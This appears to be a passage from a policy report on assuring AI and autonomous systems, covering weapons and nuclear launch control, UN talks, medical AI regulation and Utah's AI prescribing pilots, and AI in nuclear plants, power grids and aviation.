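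A trick that fools one drone is likely to fool thousands of others with the same software on the same day. Defenders of autonomy point out that enemies deceive people too, and people also make mistakes without being deceived, as the Vincennes crew did when they misidentified an airliner. But soldiers differ from one another and may become suspicious.

The objection is strongest against claims that a weapon can recognise its targets, because an enemy can use disguise to fool it. It has less force against limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack. If an enemy paints a bus to look like a tank, a drone that stays within its permitted area still won't attack the bus 50 km outside it. Enemies can falsify satellite navigation signals, so the drone needs another way to check its position. With such limits, testers could bound how much harm a deceived weapon could do even if they couldn't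 predict how often it would be deceived.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the American practice of leaving human judgement undefined. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control that decision.

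The Senate committee's ban would give part of this policy the force of law. It covers the decision to launch or detonate a weapon, but not the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill on 2 June. It is also narrower than the 2022 promise, which included the information a president relies on.

A false warning can be enough to cause a wrong launch, even when only people can order one. The Soviet satellites that misled the early-warning system in 1983 could not launch anything, but they were dangerous because they could have convinced people that an attack was under way. A president with ten minutes to decide could not check an AI's analysis of radar and satellite data in any depth. A ban on automated launch decisions therefore needs to come with independent warning sensors and forces that can survive an attack, so that a president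 who doubts a warning can wait.

### The UN talks of 2026

States are discussing international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the results a few days later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the states had agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects.

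Austria's delegate complained that a few states had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control such weapons.

The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from starting treaty negotiations, because the convention works by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

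The states instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a binding treaty would be difficult to verify. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can find and attack targets by themselves but reportedly wait for an operator's final approval, partly because of standard operating procedure. Another country's inspector could examine such a drone without learning whether its owners would require that approval in a war. To check, the inspector would need access to the software and records of its use, which armed forces seldom share even with allies.

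## Assurance of medical AI

A company that makes medical AI usually has to show its evidence to an outside reviewer before it can sell the product, whereas armed forces seldom let outsiders see the evidence behind their weapons. Generally, the company develops the product under standards for managing risk and writing software, a regulator or approved private body reviews it, a hospital or clinic installs it, and the company then collects reports of harm. Software that doesn't legally count as a medical device doesn't need this review. In the United States, its legal status can depend on whether a clinician can check its advice.

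### Risk management and software classes

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under it, a manufacturer works out how a fault could endanger a patient and how likely the danger is to end in harm. Take a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, the program misses 13% of them, and one in 50 of those it misses loses some sight before the next check. The risk per patient is then:

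$$0.10 \times 0.13 \times 0.02 = 0.00026$$

That is about one patient in 3,800. The manufacturer has to reduce such risks by design first, then by adding safeguards, and only then through warnings and training. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk still exceeds them and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer can argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk.

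IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, requires developers to assume that the software will fail and to classify it by the harm that failure could cause. The classes below come from the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015.

| Class | Worst harm from a software failure | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Specify the requirements and test the finished software |
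| B | Injury that is not serious | Also document the architecture and test the individual parts |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also document the detailed design of each part |

Safeguards outside the software, including hardware limits and healthcare procedures such as a nurse confirming each dose, can lower its class. A developer can therefore do less work on the software by relying on the nurse, and the standard sets no minimum for how many errors the nurse must catch. The extra documents for class C are also of limited use for a neural network, because they describe its code and not what it learned.

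### US device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most took the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical trials.

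An update can invalidate the evidence for a machine-learning program, but reviewing every update would delay fixes. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might get permission to retrain it for a new camera if the program still detects 85% of cases in a set of test images.

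Such a plan should also limit repeated attempts. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company could guard against this by retesting the passing version on new images.

In draft guidance on AI devices published in January 2025, the FDA asks companies to describe their training and test data, report performance for different patient groups, and plan how they will monitor the product in use. For software that people work with, the FDA also recommends testing how well the person and the software perform together.

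### When a clinician's presence removes the need for review

US law doesn't treat decision-support software as a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

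A program that suggests a blood thinner to a doctor and gives its reasons may not need FDA review. The same program is a medical device if it sends the suggestion to the patient or directly to an infusion pump. FDA's guidance also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because the clinician may not have time to review the reasoning.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

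These conditions concern whether a clinician could check the advice, not how often clinicians catch mistakes. The trained physicians who followed planted errors in the Pakistani trial could have checked the advice too. As with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, a person's approval can exempt a system from outside review even if nobody has measured how reliably that person catches errors.

### Advice to a clinician

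Poor advice from medical AI can spread without review. For example, hundreds of US hospitals had access to a sepsis alert made by the records company Epic, although FDA had not reviewed it. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis, and it missed two thirds of the patients who did. Epic later overhauled the model.

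When an advisory AI system misses a case, the clinician can still notice that the patient is ill, so patients may be no worse off than before the hospital bought the system. That protection weakens if staff start to treat a missing alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, as readers in the Nottingham mammography study seem to have done with unmarked areas.

### Autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

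Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care clinics. The staff who photographed the patients' eyes had no previous experience. Specialist graders determined the correct answers from more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the minimums set beforehand, 85% and 82.5%, but the data are compatible with a detection rate as low as 82%.

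Accuracy has varied much more in later tests of similar products. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening algorithms on photographs from nearly 24,000 US veterans, and detection rates ranged from 51% to 86%. The study didn't identify which algorithm was which, so a clinic could not use it to choose a product.

Field results on access to screening are better. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), 164 young people with diabetes either had an AI eye test during a clinic visit or received a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, while 22% of those referred had an eye examination within six months.

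The machine works alone and misses one case of retinopathy in eight. Retinopathy usually develops over years, so next year's test may detect a missed case while treatment can still save the patient's sight. But the second test gives less protection than its accuracy suggests, because an eye that is hard to classify one year may be hard to classify the next.

### Autonomous treatment

Automated insulin delivery leaves little time to correct mistakes. The program can adjust the pump about every five minutes, up to 288 times a day, so no clinician could approve each change. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. Most systems still require users to enter their meals, and many use conventional control formulas rather than neural networks.

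Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to an automated insulin delivery system or an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Over six months, the automated group's share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person in the automated group had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids from lack of insulin, after a fault in the insulin tubing.

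No one in the automated group had a severe low, but the group had only 112 people, or about 56 person-years of use. By the rule of 3/n, this shows only that the rate of severe lows was at most about 5 per 100 person-years.

A much larger study by Karges and colleagues (2025) found a difference that this trial could not have detected. Among nearly 14,000 young people with type 1 diabetes, mostly in Germany, those with automated insulin delivery had fewer comas from low glucose than those without it (0.62 against 0.91 per 100 person-years) but more ketoacidosis (1.74 against 0.96). At those rates, 56 person-years of use in a trial would produce about 1 case of ketoacidosis with automated delivery and 0.5 without it. Doctors had not assigned the treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the results are a reason to look for the cause of the additional ketoacidosis,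 and perhaps to improve warnings about blocked tubing.

Faulty sensors can endanger many patients at once. In November 2025, Abbott warned that about three million of its Libre 3 glucose sensors in the United States might give falsely low readings. It had received reports worldwide of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. A falsely low reading can lead a person to skip insulin, and an automated pump that uses the sensor would withhold it too. The insulin safety case described earlier addressed the opposite fault, a reading that was too high.

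### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe drugs without a doctor's prior approval. The state can waive some rules for companies that agree to a trial period. Its first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers prescription renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot permits 191 drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control but no injections. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment, and it must pass complex cases to a physician, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

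A second company, Legion, may renew only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and requires immediate referral to a clinician if the AI detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

The third company, Nolla Health, went further in October 2026, when its AI began issuing first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose among preapproved treatments. It serves only adults and offers only drugs applied to the skin. People with severe acne have to see a doctor.

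| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | 500 patients, daily |
| Later checks | Random samples | Monthly random samples | Weekly samples |

The Doctronic figures come from the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, but accounts of the pilot differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would provide much more evidence.

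After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first stage. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This count is lenient because each extra reviewer gives a renewal another chance to pass. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

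The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral too cautious about a third of the time. The state welcomed the caution. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. However, that would amount to a new version, and the results from the first five months would be weaker evidence about it.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the AI. The state has since removed one drug from the list and tightened the requirements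 on health records, according to the State of Utah's presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*.

Nolla has published less. The company puts clinicians' agreement with its recommendations in earlier cases at more than 96%.

### Criticism of the pilots

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's immediate suspension in April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but they later set up a joint working group with the board. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme in July was a doctor.

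The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement between physicians and the AI doesn't show that the AI is safe to work alone. It wants independent studies of whether the AI misses important problems, and points out that a renewal request can be a sign that a patient's condition is getting worse. Doctronic's pre-launch evidence had a similar weakness. In a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time (Medical Economics, 2026), but the diagnoses matched in only four cases out of five (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Treating a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether to continue a drug.

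Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, considers Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injuries. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received. Nolla's contract is clearer, because under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company's terms of service may not limit its liability for harm caused by the AI.

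Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether Nolla's system was a medical device that needed FDA review. The exemption for decision support looks hard to claim because the software analyses photographs and, after the first stage, no doctor sees its advice before the patient gets a prescription. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked FDA for permission.

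### Could 100 or 500 patients reveal a rare serious error?

Even if none of Nolla's first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the rate of serious harm could be as high as 3%. If none of 500 patients is, it could still be as high as 0.6%. These stages can therefore reveal a common fault, such as an AI that regularly ignores allergies, but probably not a rare one. If the AI makes a serious error once in 10,000 prescriptions, the chance that a set of 600 prescriptions would include one is about 6%. Reviewers would need to check about 30,000 prescriptions for a 95% chance of encountering such an error, and they would also have to recognise it.

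Doctronic's 1,250 cases would give an upper bound of 0.24% on the rate of serious errors, or 2,400 in every million renewals. Spread evenly over 191 drugs, the cases come to six or seven per drug. They could easily include no patient who had become pregnant while taking a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus.

Agreement rates can't fill this gap. According to Utah's presentation, physicians agree with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agree with each other. If they question 9% of its recommended renewals, they will disagree with 900 out of 10,000, and a single fatal error would be one of those 900. Legion has to achieve more than 98% agreement in its first stage, so it can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. But a rule based only on agreement gives a fatal renewal the same weight as a request for another blood test.

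The restrictions on drugs provide more protection than the number of patients does. Acne creams seldom do irreversible harm, though some are unsafe in pregnancy and an AI might mistake a skin cancer for acne. The same 600 patients would be far too few to justify letting an AI start people on blood thinners. Utah could add test cases with planted dangers, such as a new pregnancy or a conflicting prescription, and measure how often the AI and the reviewing doctors detect them.

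### Clinical safety rules in Britain

England has rules for digital health products in addition to medical device law. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must keep a log of hazards, write a clinical safety case and appoint a qualified clinician to oversee this work. DCB0160 puts similar duties on the health organisation that installs the product. This division makes sense because a safe product can become dangerous in a particular hospital, for example if its alerts go to a screen that nobody watches at night.

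Compliance is mandatory but often incomplete. Cockburn cites research that found only 25.6% of the digital technologies in use in NHS organisations to be fully assured. For the rest, about three quarters, patients and staff lacked the full evidence that the rules require, though an incomplete safety case doesn't mean that a product is harmful. The figure covers digital technology in general, not only AI.

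*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, groups the commission's recommendations under three themes: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life; responsibility and safe management across the health system; and trust, transparency and predictability. The first two suit AI better than a single check before sale, because retraining can change a product and local working practices can make it unsafe.

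Members of the public told the commission that they valued human connection and human oversight, and wanted AI and people each to do what they are good at. The commission's chairs also want AI to reduce health inequalities. Requiring oversight can conflict with reducing inequalities if a community has too few clinicians to provide it. The commission's recommendations are advice, so their effect depends on what the government, regulators and the NHS adopt.

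### How EU device law fits with the AI Act

Unlike US law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to review the evidence. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III, the strictest, if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Closed-loop treatment systems are also in class III.

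The AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need a notified body's review, so its requirements for high-risk systems are due to apply to them from August 2028. The manufacturer can combine the evidence for the AI Act and medical device law in one file.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act's annex, so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers had complained of overlapping requirements. The change would remove some duplicate work, but device law would need its own rules on matters such as training data to keep patients equally protected.

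### Where no clinician is available

The case for autonomy is strongest when the alternative is no care. Most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, and the Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural care. If a clinician must approve every prescription renewal, a patient who can't reach a clinician may stop taking a drug they need.

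The eye-screening results suggest how large the benefit could be in a group of 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have retinopathy. If 22% attend when referred to a specialist, as in ACCESS, the specialists examine 220 people and find at most about 22 cases. If all 1,000 have the AI test instead, it flags 87 people with the disease and about 84 without it. In ACCESS, 64% of the young people whom the AI referred went on to see a specialist. At that rate, the specialists would examine about 110 people and find 56 cases. The figures come from different groups of patients, so this is only an illustration, but an imperfect test can save more sight than a better one if many more people take it.

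The AI still depends on specialists to treat the 56 patients. Doctronic also depends on physicians. Its AI referred 28% of requests to physicians, who agreed that 69% of those, about 19% of all requests, needed their attention. In a town without even remote access to a physician, nearly one patient in five would be left without an answer.

The shortage argument is also weaker for patients who already have a doctor. Utah's pilots are open to people in Salt Lake City as well as in remote counties, and Doctronic charges only $4 for a renewal. If cheap renewals replace appointments, doctors lose chances to notice new symptoms. Patients may lose a check that prevents serious harm if their doctor currently examines them and checks blood tests, but they may lose little if the doctor just approves a queue of requests between appointments.

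Clinicians can stay involved without approving every decision. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, AI helped radiologists concentrate their second readings on the riskiest mammograms. Utah could let AI renew prescriptions for drugs where patients and doctors can correct an error over weeks, and reserve physicians' time for drugs that can cause sudden or permanent harm. To find out whether patients benefit, the state would have to compare their missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions with those of similar patients who renew in the usual way. It planned to measure most benefits only in the later stages, after physicians have stopped approving each renewal in advance.

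## Assurance of AI in critical infrastructure

Utah limits which drugs its AI may prescribe, while regulators of nuclear plants, power grids and aircraft pay more attention to the AI's role. AI that advises might warn that a pump bearing is wearing out, and an engineer decides whether to replace it. AI that controls a process within fixed limits might adjust the flow of cooling water between a minimum and a maximum that separate equipment enforces. AI that performs the protective function decides by itself when to shut the plant down.

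Regulators accept the first two roles more readily because something else can stop an error. The engineer can inspect the bearing, and a conventional trip can shut the plant down if the AI lets it overheat. If the AI is the trip, there may be no other safeguard to stop its errors. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

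### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the consultancy Adelard to work out how it could safely allow AI in nuclear operations. The resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is advice to the regulator, not ONR policy. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy. Most of the examples in the table are illustrative.

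| Level | What the AI may do | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present information without suggesting an action | Finds the procedure for a stuck valve | Operators may not notice what it leaves out |
| Advice | Suggest actions that a person has to accept | Recommends replacing a pump | Operators may rely on it too much, or ignore it after false alarms |
| Limited control | Take simple actions of limited scope | Adjusts one valve up to a set limit | Engineers can list the ways it might fail but not predict when it will |
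| Full autonomy | Plan and carry out sequences of actions across several systems | Takes a plant through start-up | Nobody can list everything it might do |

Adelard would probably restrict full autonomy to uses that do not affect safety and uses where outside constraints make every possible action safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It wants researchers to develop assurance methods for lower levels of autonomy first.

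Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software in all but the simplest applications. The British nuclear industry justifies software with evidence that the developers followed excellent practice at every stage and that independent assessors have thoroughly examined the result. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for AI, because good practice for developing it is still changing and assessors can often do little more than test the trained model from the outside.

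An operator can still make a case for using AI, because it has to justify the whole system and not the AI component alone. The operator might show that the AI's failures can't cause a hazard, that other equipment or people prevent the hazard, or that the AI removes a larger risk than it adds. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives an example of the last argument. Workers handle some radioactive materials through gloves fixed to a sealed box. An AI that did this work might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation exposure the workers would avoid.

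The joint paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. When AI helps to design a safety system, a failure could be serious, but engineers can verify the design before anyone builds it. There may be no time to verify the output of an AI that runs a control or protection system, in which case either the AI has to work or something more robust has to make up for its failures.

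The three regulators say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The statistical methods described earlier can set an upper bound on failures in conditions that resemble the tests, but reactor protection has to work in accidents that have hardly ever happened. The paper expressly sets no requirements and gives no guidance, and acceptance by one regulator doesn't commit the other two.

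### How separate protection reduces the evidence needed

The three regulators favour the simplest technology that will do the job. Where AI is still worth using, conventional equipment can limit its actions, so the AI does not have to be nearly as reliable.

Suppose a plant can tolerate one accident in 100,000 years and has a conventional trip that fails once in 10,000 demands. An AI that controls the process must then cause a demand on the trip no more than once every ten years. By the rule of 3/n, three years of operation at ten similar plants without such a demand would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the AI meets this limit.

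Now suppose the roles are reversed, so that a conventional controller causes a demand once every ten years and the AI is the trip. The AI can be allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and to show that it meets this limit, testers would need to run it through 30,000 realistic emergencies without a failure. The plant is equally safe in both cases, but testers can practically demonstrate this only in the first.

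The first arrangement still requires the conventional trip to cover every accident the AI could cause. Settings that are each safe alone may be dangerous in combination. If an AI controls ten settings with ten possible values each, there are 10 billion combinations, and checking one per second in a simulator would take 317 years. Engineers therefore need either an argument from physics that covers all the combinations or an AI that controls fewer settings. AI outputs can also be sensitive to sensor noise, which may wear out a valve by moving it back and forth all day, even if it never leaves its permitted range.

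Adelard points out that if limits make every output safe, even a random number generator would be safe inside them. The operator still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller, because otherwise there is no reason to accept the extra complexity.

An AI that is not connected to the reactor can also raise the risk. In an example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down. If such shutdowns rise from one a year to three, the yearly chance that the protection fails when needed roughly triples. An operator who classified the AI as an office tool might never have looked for this effect.

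Monitoring the AI helps less than expected because, according to Adelard, a task that requires AI is unlikely to have a conventional fallback. Control would probably pass to a person instead. Adelard also warns against treating an AI's own confidence score as a probability.

### IEC 61511 and IEC 62443

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard that limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for an operator's response to an alarm, also covers automatic protection. The plant has to manage every part of each protective function, including the sensor and the valve or switch, from the first hazard analysis until the equipment goes out of service.

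Regular testing is an important part of this because a stuck valve gives no sign of trouble until someone needs it. If a valve fails dangerously at a rate λ and the plant tests it at intervals of T, the average probability that it has already failed when needed is approximately:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A valve that fails once in 50 years and is tested every year has a failure probability of 0.01. Testing it every three months reduces this to 0.0025. Repeating a test more often doesn't reduce errors that an AI has learned, because a neural network that misreads a rare combination of pressures will misread it both before and after the test.

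Most safety functions under IEC 61511 use restricted programming languages in which engineers connect standard blocks. Software written in more general languages has to meet IEC 61508, and there is no settled way to show that a neural network does. AI is easier to accept in the plant's ordinary control system, as long as the safety functions don't depend on it.

IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. The plant operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls every connection between them. The operator then chooses a security level from 1 to 4 for each zone. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Security level 3 describes an attacker, so it is a different measure from SIL 3, which describes a failure rate.

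The two standards depend on each other, because an attacker can defeat protection that hardly ever fails by chance. In 2017, hackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack was discovered because the controllers shut the plant down. If an AI needs data from the whole plant and sends it to a supplier's computers, the new connections may give attackers a path to both the control system and the protection that backs it up. The connections would then be a common cause of failure in two layers that engineers had treated as independent.

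### Government advice on industrial AI

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The main joint government advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote this non-binding advice with seven other agencies, including those of Britain, Canada and Germany, and published it on 3 December 2025.

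The principles state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and that operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. Operators should also set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation, and keep staff able to run the plant by hand. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses. Since suppliers now build AI into ordinary industrial products, buyers should insist on knowing where it is and being able to turn it off.

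CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a human in the loop, but they also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. So in a fast process, operators would need conventional limits as well as human approval, or would have to keep AI out of active control.

The principles include a fictional assessment of an AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk listed in the assessment is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a fault is more dangerous, especially if the company has cut back inspections because it relies on the predictions. An operator who copied the example would leave out the error most likely to destroy the generator.

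The agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment. In the United States, NIST plans to adapt its voluntary risk framework for critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note published in April, proposes a profile that would help operators state their requirements to suppliers and would address needs such as predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation. The note invites contributions and sets no requirements.

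### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. AI did not cause the blackout. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E's summary of the official inquiry, lists causes including unstable oscillations, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected themselves. ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators, and the inquiry panel also included regulators.

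The blackout shows how little time operators have once a cascade begins. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), except the last, which comes from the panel's earlier factual report, as quoted by the trade publication Enlit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
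| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The last link to France trips and the system collapses |

The whole sequence took 26 seconds. Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

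The problem was excessive voltage. Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, and in Spain each loss pushed it higher. Many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, but in Spain they had to connect them manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

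Automatic equipment also failed to stop the cascade. Relays disconnected customers, as they should when a grid has too little generation, but disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Human operators had faced a similar conflict earlier that day, when their measures against the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage.

The first significant swings in voltage began at 10:30, so operators had up to two hours to make the system more robust before the cascade. Once the system started to fail, they had a few seconds to prevent its collapse. Judging whether people can oversee a grid therefore depends on when we start measuring the time they have to act.

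A response within seconds has to be automatic, but it doesn't have to use AI. A conventional controller can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold. ENTSO-E calls for generators to help control voltage as it changes, and for emergency plans that deal with rapid changes in voltage. It considers the solutions already technically feasible.

### Aviation

Aviation has the most developed process for approving AI, though it is incomplete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares decisions with people.

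| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person to perceive or understand something | Highlights the runway in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Recommends an airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a person's direction | Flies the diversion the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal and takes some decisions under supervision | Changes the route with the pilot as a storm moves |
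| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can still override it | Flies a drone whose remote operator responds to alerts |
| 3B | Decides and acts when nobody can override it | Lands the aircraft after the pilot loses consciousness |

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the AI will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and show that the trained model still behaves as required once installed on the aircraft's computer. They would also have to show that people can work with the AI safely. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. The proposed rules can change before EASA adopts them.

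The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA designed its proposal with this in mind. The Commission's 2025 proposal for medical devices would create a similar arrangement.

In the United States, the FAA published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess a learned system as a fixed version, but evidence about a learning system may be out of date by the next flight. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and apply that experience to harder ones. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and operate it. The roadmap is a plan and doesn't give manufacturers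 a way to comply with the law.

Both regulators expect to draw on industry standards. The most important one for AI is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE, which have published many of aviation's existing standards. It sets out a process for developing components that use machine learning. The first edition is meant for models that finish training before they enter service. The standard was still a draft in 2025 after several years of work. Once it is published, each regulator must still recognise it before it becomes an accepted way to comply.

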